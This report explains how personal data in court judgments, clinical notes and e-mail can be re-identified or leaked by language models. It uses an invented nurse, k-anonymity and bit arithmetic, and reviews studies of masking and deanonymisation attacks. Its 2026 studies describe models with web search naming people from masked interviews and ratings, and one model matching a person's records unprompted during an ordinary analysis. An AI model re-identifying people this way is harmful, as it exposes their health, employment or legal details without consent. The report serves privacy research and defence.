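# Personal data in legal, clinical and e-mail text, and the identification risks for machine learning

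## Personal data in text, and two ways machine learning can expose it

Court decisions, health records and e-mail are valuable for training language models, the programs behind chatbots and automatic writing tools, but they contain many details about real people. These details can be exposed in two ways. A reader can work out who a text describes even after the names are removed, or a model trained on the text can produce someone's details in its output. Lawyers, health officials and computer scientists have all written about these risks, often using the same words in different senses.

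### What counts as personal data

In European law, personal data is any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, explains this definition in *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft for public consultation. Information can relate to a person through its content, the purpose someone uses it for, or the effect it has. For example, location records that a taxi firm collects to plan its routes are about cars, but they also relate to the drivers because they show when a driver takes a break. Identifying a person means distinguishing them from others in some context, so that someone could treat them differently, and this doesn't require a name. The board's example is a street on CCTV where many people wear black suits and many walk dogs, but only one person in a black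 suit is walking a dog. White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* in October 2026 that the member states want to keep the existing definition of personal data while they negotiate changes to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

Personally identifiable information, or PII, is the American and technical term, and it is less consistently defined. *PII*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists several official definitions. A narrow one covers information that can distinguish or trace a person's identity, alone or together with other information. A broad one adds anything linked to the person, including medical, financial and employment information. People who build software mostly use the term even more narrowly, for strings that a program can search for, such as names,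 addresses and account numbers. In that sense, a diagnosis in a sentence about a named patient is personal data but not PII, so a tool that removes PII will leave the diagnosis in the text.

Protected health information (PHI) is a term from a US law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) defines it as information about a person's health, care or payment for care that identifies the person or could reasonably be used to identify them. A hospital bill with a patient's name on it is PHI, but the same name in a telephone directory is not, because nothing there connects it with health. The rules apply only to health care providers, health plans, the clearinghouses that process their transactions, and firms that handle the data on their behalf.

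A direct identifier, such as a full name, social security number, e-mail address or medical record number, can identify a person by itself. A quasi-identifier can do so only in combination with others. Examples include birth dates, towns, employers, the number of someone's criminal convictions and the places they have visited. No list of quasi-identifiers can be complete, because almost any fact about a person can be one if somebody else knows it. *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)* (Pilán, Lison and colleagues, 2022) labels the identifying details in 1,268 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights as direct or quasi-identifiers, so that others can test masking software on them.

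A sensitive attribute is a fact that could harm a person if others learned it, such as a diagnosis or a conviction, whether or not it helps to identify anyone. Others can learn such a fact even when they can't match any document to the person. Pilán and colleagues give the example of a collection of court judgments in which everyone of one nationality received the same verdict. Anyone who knows that a particular person of that nationality is in the collection can infer that person's verdict without knowing which judgment is theirs.

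### One nurse in three documents

Ilse Tarrowby is an invented nurse whose hospital dismissed her after an illness. She appears in a court judgment, a discharge summary from a different hospital, and an e-mail thread between two colleagues. In the excerpts, which are also invented, bold marks direct identifiers and italics mark quasi-identifiers.

The judgment:

> The claimant, **Ilse Tarrowby**, *born on 9 March 1983*, worked *from 2009* as a *night nurse* on the *dialysis unit* of *St Aldwin's Hospital in Harrowmere*, and *spoke for the unit's staff in the pay dispute of 2022*. On *2 February 2024* she fell ill with *Guillain-Barré syndrome*. The hospital dismissed her on *14 June 2024*, after *nineteen weeks* of absence, without considering a transfer to day work.

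The discharge summary:

> **Ilse Tarrowby** (record no. **00417-882**, *DOB 09/03/1983*) is a *40-year-old female nurse who works nights*. She was admitted on *2 Feb 2024* with leg weakness ten days after a stomach infection, and was diagnosed with *Guillain-Barré syndrome*. She received immunoglobulin for five days and was not ventilated. She went home on *1 Mar 2024* with a walking frame and her *twin sister* to help. She is not to work nights for six months.

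The e-mail thread:

> From **Odo Pennimarsh** (**o.pennimarsh@staldwins.example**) to **Karin Wexcombe**, *7 May 2024*. Subject: *dialysis* nights.
>
> I spoke to *Ilse's twin* yesterday. She manages the stairs again, but *nights are out until the autumn* and I can't run the unit one short. Could we advertise the post before the summer?
>
> Earlier message from **Karin Wexcombe**, *6 May 2024*: Is there a date yet for *Ilse*? Payroll keeps asking.

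The judgment contains only one direct identifier. Removing it still leaves a short biography, including her part in a pay dispute that a local newspaper may well have covered. Pilán and colleagues note that medical records often contain a fairly narrow set of identifiers, while court cases describe the lives of plaintiffs and witnesses freely and at length. The discharge summary mostly fits this pattern. Its identifiers cluster at the top, where software can find them, though the twin sister is mentioned among the clinical facts.

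Ilse neither wrote nor received the e-mail. The message text omits her surname, so a stranger could not tell who she is, but Karin Wexcombe can identify her from her first name alone. The thread also names two other people. Odo Pennimarsh's worries about staffing are his personal data, just as the detail about the stairs is Ilse's.

Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare disorder in which the immune system attacks the nerves, is both a sensitive attribute, because it is private, and a quasi-identifier, because few nurses in any one town will have had it. The diagnosis does not appear in the e-mail, but the remarks there about stairs and night work also concern her health. In the European sense, the health information in all three documents is personal data. Under HIPAA, it is PHI in the discharge summary, but the judgment falls outside the rules because a court is not a health care provider. The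 e-mail is probably excluded too, because the definition of PHI that NIST reprints in its 2023 guide to de-identifying government data leaves out employment records that a health care provider holds as an employer.

Someone else might have put the italics in slightly different places. Papadopoulou, Lison and colleagues (2022), in *Bootstrapping Text Anonymization Models with Distant Supervision*, point out that there can be several acceptable ways to mask a text. If the workplace and the illness together single out Ilse, hiding either one may be enough, and the text gives no basis for choosing between them.

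### What masking does to a sentence

Three words for ways of hiding a person's identity in a text have different meanings, though people often use them interchangeably. Applying each to the same sentence about Ilse shows how they differ.

| Treatment | Result |
|---|---|
| None | St Aldwin's Hospital in Harrowmere dismissed Ilse Tarrowby, a night nurse on its dialysis unit, on 14 June 2024 after she fell ill with Guillain-Barré syndrome. |
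| De-identification | XXXX in XXXX dismissed XXXX, a night nurse on its dialysis unit, in 2024 after she fell ill with Guillain-Barré syndrome. |
| Pseudonymisation | Employer B in Town 4 dismissed Claimant 27, a night nurse on its dialysis unit, on 14 June 2024 after she fell ill with Guillain-Barré syndrome. |
| Anonymisation | An employer dismissed a worker after a long illness. |

De-identification removes or replaces the identifiers on a list, whether or not the person can still be identified. The best-known list is HIPAA's, and HHS accepts that data treated this way still carries a very small risk of identification. Pilán and colleagues argue that working from a list removes too little, because a person's looks, job or political opinions are seldom on it. They add that it also removes too much, since software told to mask dates will mask every date, including those that don't help identify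 anyone.

Pseudonymisation replaces identifiers with codes or invented values, but a link to the person remains somewhere. In the example, the court's registry would keep a table linking Claimant 27 to Ilse Tarrowby. EDPB (2025) explains that anyone with such a table, or an equivalent secret key, can reconnect the data to the person, so pseudonymised data is still personal data. The replacement can also be a realistic invented name, which can help hide real names that the software misses. In a study NIST mentions, reviewers could not tell the few missed names from the invented ones around them. A badly chosen label, however, can still identify the person. In NIST's example, the label "patient" hides George Washington but "president" does not.

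Institutions disagree about what pseudonymisation covers. According to the *De-Identification Handbook*, the European board extends the term to the treatment of quasi-identifiers such as age ranges, while the NIST guide and an international standard use it more narrowly. The handbook suggests that they disagree partly because the GDPR never uses the word "de-identification".

Anonymisation means changing data so that no one can identify the person by means reasonably likely to be used. The EDPB requires the chance of identification to be insignificant in practice, not zero. NIST advises against using the word because it suggests that the process cannot be reversed, which no technique can guarantee. Even the bland last row of the table would not be anonymous under the heading "Harrowmere, dialysis unit".

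But a doctor can learn nothing about Guillain-Barré syndrome from that row, and a lawyer cannot tell why the nurse won or lost. Invented substitutes for the missing facts would not help either of them. Papadopoulou and colleagues note that a clinical report is of little interest to doctors unless its symptoms, treatment and outcome come from a real patient, and that a court's wording must generally stay unchanged, apart from the personal identifiers.

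### Language models and their appetite for such text

A language model is a program that estimates how likely each possible next word is, given the words before it. During training, the program processes real text, its estimates are compared with the word that actually follows, and the model's internal numbers, which may run to many billions, are adjusted to make that word slightly more likely. Some models learn instead to fill in missing words in the middle of a sentence. Developers first train a model on a very large and varied collection of text, a stage called pretraining, from which it learns grammar and much general knowledge. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, specialised body of text. Papadopoulou and colleagues, for instance, fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pretrained gap-filling model, to recognise words that tend to reveal a person's identity, using short Wikipedia biographies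 in which software had already marked the words to hide.

Developers want legal, clinical and e-mail text because each contains language that is hard to find elsewhere. Hospital notes are full of abbreviations and half-sentences, and record how an illness developed and what the doctors tried. A judgment sets out the facts of a dispute and the reasoning that leads from them to a result. E-mail shows how people at work ask for things, stall and make decisions, which a program needs in order to draft replies or search an inbox. Asking permission from everyone in the text is rarely practical. Pilán and colleagues observe that the holder of a collection may have no means of contacting the people in it, or there may be too many to contact.

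### Re-identification and leakage

Re-identification means working out which real person a masked text is about. Someone who has the text combines it with auxiliary information, meaning anything they already know or can look up elsewhere. Leakage means that a model reveals personal data from a text it was trained on. The person who receives the data may never have seen the text and may have access only to the model. Leakage is possible because a trained model can sometimes reproduce particular passages from its training text, which researchers call memorisation.

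Suppose the court publishes its judgment with Ilse's name masked, and no developer trains a model on it. A former colleague reads about a night nurse on a dialysis unit who spoke for the staff in a pay dispute, recognises her, and learns her diagnosis. This is re-identification without a model. Language models can also re-identify people. *A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization* (Deußer, Sparrenberg and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which models such as GPT-3.5 inferred people's identities from the context that ordinary masking had left behind. A model used this way is a tool for reading the document, which need not have been in its training data.

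Now suppose the hospital that treated Ilse fine-tunes a model on its unmasked discharge summaries but keeps the summaries themselves confidential. A clerk uses the model to draft a letter about another patient, and the draft contains Ilse's name and diagnosis. This exposes her personal data without anyone having to work out her identity from masked text.

The two risks arise differently, so a remedy for one may not reduce the other. Locking the summaries away kept outsiders from studying them but did not reduce the risk of leakage from the model. Developers often try to prevent leakage by scrubbing, which means automatically detecting and masking identifiers before training. Deußer and colleagues describe a Swedish clinical language model whose developers pseudonymised all the notes before training and found little or no loss in performance. A model trained on such notes can reproduce an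 original name only if the software missed it. However, anyone who got hold of the notes could still try to recognise the patients.

The research literature does not always distinguish re-identification from leakage. Deußer and colleagues, for example, classify membership inference as a form of re-identification. In a typical membership inference attack, someone who already has a person's record tests whether a model was trained on it. The attacker knows from the start whose record it is and learns from the model that it was in the training data, which can be sensitive in itself if the data came from, say, a psychiatric clinic.

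One risk can also follow the other. A model trained on the masked judgment might repeat the passage about the night nurse, the dialysis unit and the pay dispute. The output would not name Ilse Tarrowby, and most readers would learn nothing about her, but her former colleague would recognise her as easily as from the judgment.

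## How ordinary details single out one person

Ilse Tarrowby's former colleague recognised her from details that each fit other people. Many people are nurses, many work nights, and a pay dispute involves a whole staff, but each detail rules out most of the people who fit the others. How quickly the group of possible people shrinks depends on how rare each detail is and how many people there were to begin with.

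### Anonymity sets and k-anonymity

An attacker is anyone who tries to identify the person in a text, and the anonymity set is the group of people who fit everything the attacker knows. *Privacy Considerations for Internet Protocols* (Cooper, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2013) defines the set from the perspective of a particular attacker, so a text that hides someone from one reader can identify them to another. Suppose the court masks Ilse's name, town and hospital. To a stranger, the judgment could be about any of several hundred night nurses on dialysis units around the country. For a colleague who knows the eight night nurses at St Aldwin's and remembers which of them fell ill, the anonymity set contains only Ilse.

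The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney turned this idea into a rule for publishing tables. In *k-Anonymity*, Sweeney (2002) defines a table as k-anonymous if every combination of quasi-identifiers in it appears in at least k rows, each describing a different person. Her example is a table of patients with k = 2. It shortens birth dates to the year and ZIP codes (five-digit American postal codes) to the first four digits, so that each patient matches at least one other on race, birth year, sex and area. But the two rows for black women born in 1965 both list hypertension, so the table reveals their diagnosis, just as identical verdicts in a collection of judgments can reveal the verdict in a person's case.

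The rule is hard to apply to a judgment. Sweeney assumes that whoever releases the data can tell which columns also appear in outside sources, but running text has no columns, and no list of its quasi-identifiers can be complete. Ilse's judgment would be 2-anonymous only if another judgment in the collection described the same events with the same remaining details.

### Measuring identification in bits

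A bit is the amount of information that cuts a group in half. Singling out one of N people takes log₂ N bits, because that is how many halvings reduce N people to one. A detail that fits a fraction p of the group supplies −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit if it fits half of them and about 10 bits if it fits one in a thousand. The EFF, an American digital rights group, calculated that picking one person out of the world's population in 2007 took just under 33 bits. A postal code supplies more bits when fewer people live there. By the EFF's figures, living in ZIP code 90210, which had 21,733 residents, supplied about 18 bits, while living in 40203, which had 452, supplied almost 24.

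In a country with 9 million residents, singling someone out takes about 23 bits of information. Suppose the person lives in a postal area of 5,000 people and ages are spread evenly over 80 years, which gives 29,200 possible birth dates.

| Detail | Share of residents who fit | Bits | Residents left, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 1 in 2 | 1.0 | 4,500,000 |
| Birth date | 1 in 29,200 | 14.8 | 154 |
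| Postal area | 1 in 1,800 | 10.8 | 0.09 |
| Total | 1 in about 105 million | 26.6 | 0.09 |

The last figure, 0.09, is the expected number of other residents with the same sex, birth date and postal area. This means there is about a one in twelve chance that anyone else matches, so the three details will usually identify the person.

If the attacker knows that the person was a patient of a hospital with 50,000 patients, singling them out takes only about 16 bits, almost exactly what sex and birth date together supply. Those two details leave 154 people in the whole country, but an average of only 0.86 chance matches among the hospital's patients. This is still too many for a confident identification. In a group of N people, log₂ N bits leave about one chance match on average, and each further bit halves that number. If each patient was admitted once, and admissions were spread evenly over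 a year, knowing the month of admission would reduce the average number of chance matches at the hospital from 0.86 to 0.07.

### Details that overlap

These sums assume that the details are independent, so that knowing one reveals nothing about the others. *Quantifying the information content of personal data* (Cook, 2017) adds up the bits for sex, region and birthday because they are probably not much correlated. Cook also notes in *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate* that sex and age are slightly correlated, because more babies are boys but women live longer. Many other pairs of details are much more strongly correlated.

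A patient's hospital and postal area partly overlap as identifying details, because patients tend to live near their hospital. If 2,000 of the 5,000 people in the postal area are among the hospital's 50,000 patients, the area adds only 4.6 bits for a reader who already knows the hospital, compared with 10.8 bits on its own. Details in a narrative can overlap completely. Ilse's judgment gives the date she fell ill, the date of her dismissal and the nineteen weeks between them, but the interval adds nothing for a reader who has both dates.

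*Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000) describes two ZIP codes in the 1990 US census where most residents belonged to one age group. One, home to a campus of the State University of New York, had 5,418 residents, of whom 4,666 were aged 19 to 24. That age band allows only 4,380 combinations of sex and birth date, so a student there could expect to share both with about one other resident, compared with 0.09 if the residents' ages had been evenly spread. Such clustering can also help an attacker identify people outside the main age group. The other ZIP code, in Chicago, consisted mainly of a retirement community and had fewer than twelve residents under 65, so an age of 40 would have come close to identifying someone.

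### The 87% and 63% estimates

Sweeney's paper estimated that ZIP code, sex and full date of birth were likely to identify 87% of the US population uniquely. With a town or city in place of the ZIP code, the figure was 53%, and with a county it was 18%. Six years later, *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* (Golle, 2006) put the ZIP code figure at 63%, using the 2000 census. Golle got 61% for 1990, so the later census does not explain the lower figure. He was not certain why the estimates differed, but suspected that the gap came partly from the 1990 census tables, which did not list the full data by ZIP code.

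A more likely reason, at least for much of the gap, is that they counted differently. Sweeney divided the residents of each ZIP code into age bands and compared the number of people in each band with the number of possible combinations of sex and birth date. If there were no more people than combinations, she counted everyone in the band as unique, and otherwise no one. But some people share a combination even when there are enough for everyone to have a different one. The band from 25 to 34 has 7,300 combinations. If 7,000 people of that age live in a ZIP code, Sweeney's method counts all of them as unique, although the expected number is only about 2,700. If 7,500 live there, it counts none, although the expected number is still about 2,700.

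Golle calculated that expected number directly. He took the number of men and women of each age in each area from the census and assumed that their birthdays fell evenly over the year. If n people of the same sex and birth year live in an area, the expected number whose birthday no one else in the group shares is n × (364/365)ⁿ⁻¹. For 100 people, that is about 76. In *Simulating identification by zip code, sex, and birthdate*, Cook shows the same effect by randomly assigning sexes and birth dates to the 9,330 residents of an imaginary ZIP code. In ten runs, between 84% and 86% of them were unique, whereas Sweeney's rule would count all of them as unique if their ages were evenly spread. Her estimate is therefore probably too high, and Golle's is better for that period.

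Golle also measured how much giving less detail protects people. The table shows the share of the US population in 2000 that had a unique combination of sex, date of birth and location.

| Date of birth given as | With ZIP code | With county |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Month and year | 4.2% | 0.2% |
| Full date | 63.3% | 14.8% |

People whose details are not unique may still share them with only a few others. Grouping the population by county and full date of birth put 43.6% of people in groups of five or fewer.

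### What makes some texts riskier than others

The same arithmetic explains why some kinds of text expose people more than others. The risk depends on how distinctive the details are, whether an attacker can look them up, how much knowing that someone is in the collection narrows the list of candidates, whether several texts about one person can be linked, and how much effort the search takes.

Rare details identify a person more precisely than common ones. If one resident in a hundred is a nurse, Ilse's occupation provides fewer than 7 bits of identifying information, but only one person spoke for the dialysis unit's staff in the 2022 pay dispute, so that detail singles her out. If a court masks her birth date but leaves in her role in the dispute, it has removed the less revealing detail. A narrative can therefore be riskier than a form, even when the form contains more of the items people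 usually think of as identifiers.

A distinctive detail helps an attacker only if they can find out whom it fits. Sweeney bought the voter list of Cambridge, Massachusetts, which linked names to birth dates, for twenty dollars and compared it with supposedly anonymous medical data on state employees. William Weld, then the state's governor, was one of six people on the list with his birth date. Three of the six were men, and Weld was the only one of those three in his ZIP code, so she could pick out his medical records.

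Sweeney later studied the Personal Genome Project, whose volunteers share their DNA for research. According to Schneier's *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (2013), about 579 of the 1,130 volunteers her team reviewed had given their ZIP code, sex and date of birth. Sweeney used voter rolls and other public records to name 241 of them, or 42%, and 97% of those names were correct, allowing for nicknames. The 42% is well below either estimate of how many Americans are unique, presumably because many people were missing from the records she searched. In *New Study Shows Need for De-identification Best Practices*, the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, called her work important but rejected the idea that it was an indictment of de-identification. Golle's table gives that view some support, since nearly all such volunteers would have matched more than one person if they had given only their year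 of birth instead of the full date. Giving only the year protects people much less when the text also tells a story about them.

Knowing that someone is in a collection helps the attacker by shrinking N, as the hospital example showed, and by confirming that there is a record to find. If Ilse might not be in the collection, the one judgment that seems to fit her could be about another nurse. But a large crowd offers little protection to someone who has revealed far more than enough to be singled out. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) used language models to match professional profiles on LinkedIn with accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum. The system was set to skip uncertain cases so that 90% of the matches it proposed were correct. It found 68% of the right accounts among 1,000 candidates and 55% among 89,000.

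Linking two texts adds together their bits of identifying information, with any overlap counted once. Ilse's judgment and her discharge summary both mention a nurse who works nights and fell ill with Guillain-Barré syndrome on 2 February 2024. A reader who links them can search using the dismissal, the treatment and the twin sister together. Lermen and colleagues measured the effect by splitting the film discussions of each of 9,781 Reddit users into two profiles and trying to match them. At the same 90% standard, they matched 3.1% of the users who had mentioned only one film in both halves, and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. Replacing a name with the same code in every document creates a similar risk, because an attacker can use the code to link the documents.

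### The falling cost of a search

The work of identifying someone from a text used to protect most people. An investigator had to read the text, guess which details might appear elsewhere, search for them and compare the results, and few people were worth hours of that work. A language model connected to a web search tool can now do all of this. Several studies from 2026 measured how well it works.

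In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) used interviews in which 125 scientists told an AI interviewer about their work. The AI company Anthropic had published the interviews after removing some identifying details. A model picked out 24 that seemed to mention published research, and a model with web search then looked for the publications. Li checked the most confident matches by hand and linked six interviews to specific scientific works. A joint paper only narrows the interviewee's identity to one of its authors, but some of the works were theses, which have a single author. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50.

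Lermen and colleagues tested their system on 33 interviews from the same collection. It proposed 11 names, and they judged nine to be right, but they could not confirm this because the scientists' identities are not public. They then tested it on people whose identities they knew, 338 Hacker News users who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They removed the links and other direct identifiers and had the system search the web for each person. It correctly identified 226 of them (67%), and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each search cost between $1 and $4. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who publish a link to their CV are easier to find than people who are trying to hide, so the system would probably identify a smaller share of average users.

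*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with an older matching method on film ratings that Netflix had released in 2006 without its customers' names. Each method received a few of one customer's ratings, with some of the stars altered and the dates shifted by up to three weeks, and had to find that customer's full record in a pool of 1,000 customers without searching the web. With two ratings, the fewest tested, GPT-5 succeeded in 79.2% of cases and Claude 4.5 in 53.3%. The older method succeeded in 56.0%, or 60.2% when it allowed for the full three-week shift. With eight ratings, every method found at least 97% of the customers. GPT-5's main advantage was therefore that it matched or beat a specially designed method after receiving only general instructions in plain language.

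Ko and colleagues also tested free text. They chose 40 search histories from a 2006 release by the internet company AOL, each of which repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or interests. A model with web search identified ten of the people, and public evidence supported each match. It identified only one person from 30 masked ChatGPT conversations. In another test, the researchers gave models two ten-row tables with exactly one person in common and asked for an ordinary analysis, without mentioning identification. Claude 4.5 matched that person's records in 77% of cases and GPT-5 in 13%. The tables were very small, but the result shows that a model can re-identify someone as a by-product of other work.

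The largest of these tests is in *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026). Real interviews seldom come with the interviewee's identity, so Wen and Li had a model write 822 synthetic ones, based on public information about real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit. They tested 15 combinations of model and settings. The five best included the right person among their guesses for 47.0 to 48.3% of the interviews, with average times between 41 and 258 seconds. In six of the combinations, between 89% and 97% of the names that the model marked as high-confidence were correct, so an attacker could discard most of the wrong guesses without checking them.

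Three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, identified 15 to 28% of the people without any web search. The interviews were new, so the models could not have memorised them, but they had learned public facts about the people during training. Those facts serve as auxiliary information, so cutting off a model's access to the web does not remove the risk. The model's developer also cannot control how people use a downloaded copy.

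Wen and Li then masked the names, places and organisations in 143 interviews that at least one configuration had solved. At least one configuration still succeeded on 85.3% of them, because a job combined with a project and a time period can identify someone without a name. Removing such combinations works better but also removes content. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li and Li, 2026) likewise notes that the weak clues a search can cross-check are often what makes the text useful to analyse.

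These success rates can't be applied directly to legal, clinical or e-mail text, because the tests used interviews, forum posts, ratings, search histories and chats. Other researchers have tested court decisions and clinical notes separately. Everyone in AgentDoxx also had at least one public web page, which makes a person much easier to find. When Wen and Li searched for the people behind all 1,250 of Anthropic's real interviews with scientists and other professionals, only 43 matches (3.4%) passed their repeated checks. Those checks were strict and the true identities are unknown, so this figure isn't directly comparable with 48%, but it is a reason not to apply the higher figure to everyone.

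Even within AgentDoxx, the risk varied greatly by occupation. Averaged over all configurations, 51% of the professors were identified confidently and correctly, but only 6% of the actors. Wen and Li attribute this to the public record, where a university, a research field and a list of publications together point to one professor, while a large cast shares a film credit. A night nurse would probably be harder to find than a professor, unless the local newspaper had named her in its reports on the pay dispute.

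## Court decisions: who is in them and how masked names are recovered

Besides Ilse Tarrowby, a full version of her judgment would probably mention the ward manager who gave evidence, a doctor who assessed whether she could work days, the sister who looked after her, the lawyers on both sides and the judge. Some of these people need protection too, and a reader who recognises any of them could use that to identify Ilse.

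### The parts of a judgment

The European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against states, usually divides a judgment into five parts. National courts use other headings for much the same material.

| Part | Typical details | How they help identify someone |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | Court, case number, date, parties, lawyers | The parties' names identify them directly. The case number leads to press reports and to other rulings in the same dispute. |
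| Statement of facts | Births, jobs, employers, illnesses, relatives, witnesses, dates, places, sums | Few of these details identify anyone alone, but together they often fit one person. |
| Legal framework | Statutes and earlier judgments | It seldom identifies anyone, unless it cites an earlier ruling in the same dispute. |
| Legal reasoning | The arguments, the expert evidence, the facts that mattered most | It repeats the facts that set this case apart from others. |
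| Conclusion | The outcome, any damages and costs | A newspaper may have reported the same sum. |

According to Pilán and colleagues, most personal identifiers are in the introduction and the statement of facts. Some of the details there are not on any standard list of identifiers. FAU Erlangen-Nürnberg (2026), a German university whose linguists develop masking software for courts, gives the example of the only red house in a small village.

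The names of other people in a decision can also help identify the parties. A relative often shares the party's surname. Deuber, Keuchen and Christin (2023), in *Assessing Anonymity Techniques Employed in German Court Decisions*, note that a local expert witness is harder to identify when the reader doesn't know where the case took place. An expert's name can also reveal the region. Courts are more willing to name lawyers and judges, who take part as professionals. According to *Open Data, Privacy, and Fair Information Principles* (2025), Dutch courts replace the names of private litigants with words such as "plaintiff" but leave in the names of their lawyers. A lawyer's name can help identify the client if the lawyer has written about the case on the firm's website.

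### Courts that name the parties and courts that mask them

The Strasbourg court publishes applicants' names by default, but an applicant can ask for anonymity, either with the application or later. Most courts in the United States also name the parties. American judges rely heavily on earlier decisions, which lawyers need to read and usually cite by the parties' names.

German and Swiss courts generally mask the parties. No single German statute specifies which details to mask or how. Deuber and colleagues describe courts that have written their own guidelines and others that have none, clerks who mask by hand, and single decisions that mix several techniques. The work is slow, and only 2.3% of German decisions from the preceding decade had appeared on free official portals. *Anonymity at Risk* (Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus, 2023) explains that at the Federal Supreme Court of Switzerland,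 software suggests what to mask and staff decide. It also cites at least 18 name-change requests in Switzerland over a decade, all made after someone had re-identified a convicted person.

Whether a court masks names affects which risk is greater. An ordinary Strasbourg judgment names the applicant, so the main concern is leakage. For a German or Swiss judgment, which masks names, the main concern is re-identification.

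### The facts a court cannot leave out

Courts publish decisions so that the public can check their reasoning and learn what the law requires. A published decision therefore has to state the facts that decided the case, and those facts may identify someone involved. Deuber and colleagues give the example of a malpractice case that depends on whether the doctor was a specialist in a particular field. Readers can't follow the decision without knowing the field, but naming it may point to one doctor in the region.

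The judgment in Ilse's case depends on her illness, the length of her absence and the possibility of day work. The court could leave out her birth date and her part in the pay dispute without weakening its reasoning. But if she had argued that the hospital really dismissed her for speaking up in the dispute, the court would have had to discuss her part in it, which is the detail that identifies her most precisely.

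A court can sometimes make a fact less specific. Pilán and colleagues say that "bronchitis" could become "respiratory disease" but not some other illness, because the text has to remain true. Generalising helps only when the exact fact doesn't matter. Evert (2025), in *Assessing deanonymisation risk in unstructured text*, gives the invented example of a retired scientist who crashes a silver DeLorean through a garden fence. The make of car is highly distinctive but irrelevant to who should pay for the fence, so a court loses nothing by changing it.

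### The Text Anonymization Benchmark

The 1,268 European Court of Human Rights judgments in the Text Anonymization Benchmark are useful for testing masking software because they contain the original names. Pilán and colleagues chose English-language judgments released in 2018 or earlier and excluded those that the court had already anonymised, many of which involve children. Twelve law students at the University of Oslo labelled the selected judgments. For each judgment, a student received the introduction, the statement of facts and the name of one person to protect.

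The students marked every piece of personal information, then decided whether it was a direct identifier, a quasi-identifier or harmless. A detail counted as a quasi-identifier if an outsider could plausibly know it or look it up. The date of a hospital admission would usually qualify, but the exact time of a trip to the grocery store would not. The students also flagged sensitive attributes, such as health or religion, and linked different wordings for the same thing, such as a person's full name and surname. When in doubt, they checked whether they could find the person on the web. Annotating a judgment took 22 minutes on average.

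The students marked 155,006 mentions, of which 4.4% were direct identifiers and 63.4% were quasi-identifiers. Almost half of the quasi-identifiers were dates, times or durations. The students classed 17% of people's names as direct identifiers and 65% as quasi-identifiers, because the name of a relative or lawyer identifies the protected person only indirectly.

The benchmark measures how closely a system's masking agrees with the students'. It gives separate recall scores for direct identifiers and quasi-identifiers. A detail counts as masked only if the system hides every mention of it, so a system that hides three of a hospital's four mentions has failed to mask it. Precision measures how much of the text hidden by the system was also hidden by the students, with more weight on informative words.

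A perfect score does not prove that nobody can identify the person. The students chose the same passage with the same label only about two-thirds of the time. They also did not label the legal reasoning, where a court may repeat the decisive facts. And they had to pretend that the original judgment was not public, because the exercise would have been pointless if they had considered that anyone can search for an unusual phrase from the masked text and find the version with the name. *Protecting De-identified Documents from Search-based Linkage Attacks* (2025) addresses this by rewriting masked Strasbourg judgments and counting how many word sequences still lead back to the original.

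### Drug companies in Swiss rulings

The most widely reported attack on masked rulings identified drug companies and medicines, not private individuals. Kerstin Vokinger and Urs Mühlematter of the University of Zurich examined cases that drug companies had brought to the Swiss Federal Supreme Court between 2000 and 2018 to challenge official decisions on drug prices. The court had masked the names of the companies and the medicines, but the researchers identified them in 84% of the cases, according to EDV-Gerichtstag's *Stand der Anonymisierung von Gerichtsurteilen in der Schweiz* (2022).

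The researchers built a database of 122,218 Supreme Court decisions and added decisions from the Federal Administrative Court and the Federal Office of Public Health. According to Swissinfo's *Study finds Big Data eliminates confidentiality in court judgements*, they used an algorithm and manual searches to find connections, and succeeded in less than an hour. Deuber and colleagues explain that the hour was the time allowed for each decision, and that the attack matched unmasked facts in the rulings with the health office's data. The 84% applies to the drug-price cases, not to all 122,218 decisions.

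An official list of medicines gives an attacker a small and nearly complete set of candidates, but no comparable list exists of nurses who fell ill and lost their jobs. The 84% therefore doesn't measure the share of people whom an attacker could name. Nyffenegger and colleagues mention a similar Swiss attack, in which researchers also identified companies, by taking project numbers from rulings and looking them up in a public database of government contracts. Individuals are more exposed when a public register covers the subject of their dispute, as it might for a patent holder or a licensed professional.

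### Law students against German masking

Deuber and colleagues tested a much wider range of cases. They downloaded about 356,000 decisions from the portals of the German states and narrowed them to civil and criminal cases of moderate length from 2016 to 2020. They then chose 50 that together contained all the common masking techniques. These had 484 masked passages, including names, towns, companies, courts and web addresses.

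The attackers were 54 law students, most of whom had little experience with this kind of task. Each worked alone with a web browser, had at most 35 minutes per decision, and received a €30 voucher. Several students attacked each decision. They had to record what they found, how sure they were and which sources they used. The researchers had no access to the original decisions, so they checked the confident answers by looking for public evidence themselves.

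The students gave confident answers for 184 of the 484 passages (38%), and the researchers found enough evidence to check the answers for 120 of those passages. Several students gave confident answers for some of the same passages, so there were 379 confident answers. The researchers could check 294 of these and confirmed 262. The table compares the techniques. A "chance" is one student working on a decision with one masked passage in it, whether or not the student tried to recover the passage. The success rates are approximate because they come from rounded shares.

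| Technique | Example | Share of chances | Share of confirmed successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real initials or other original letters | I. T. | 23% | 45% | 23% |
| Label plus part of the original | Company1 Ltd | 4% | 8% | 23% |
| Neutral characters for part of the original, or in its shape | 00.00.2024 | 13% | 13% | 12% |
| Label only | City1 | 9% | 8% | 10% |
| Role in the case, used from the first draft | the claimant | 23% | 12% | 6% |
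| Neutral characters that keep nothing | XXX | 29% | 15% | 6% |

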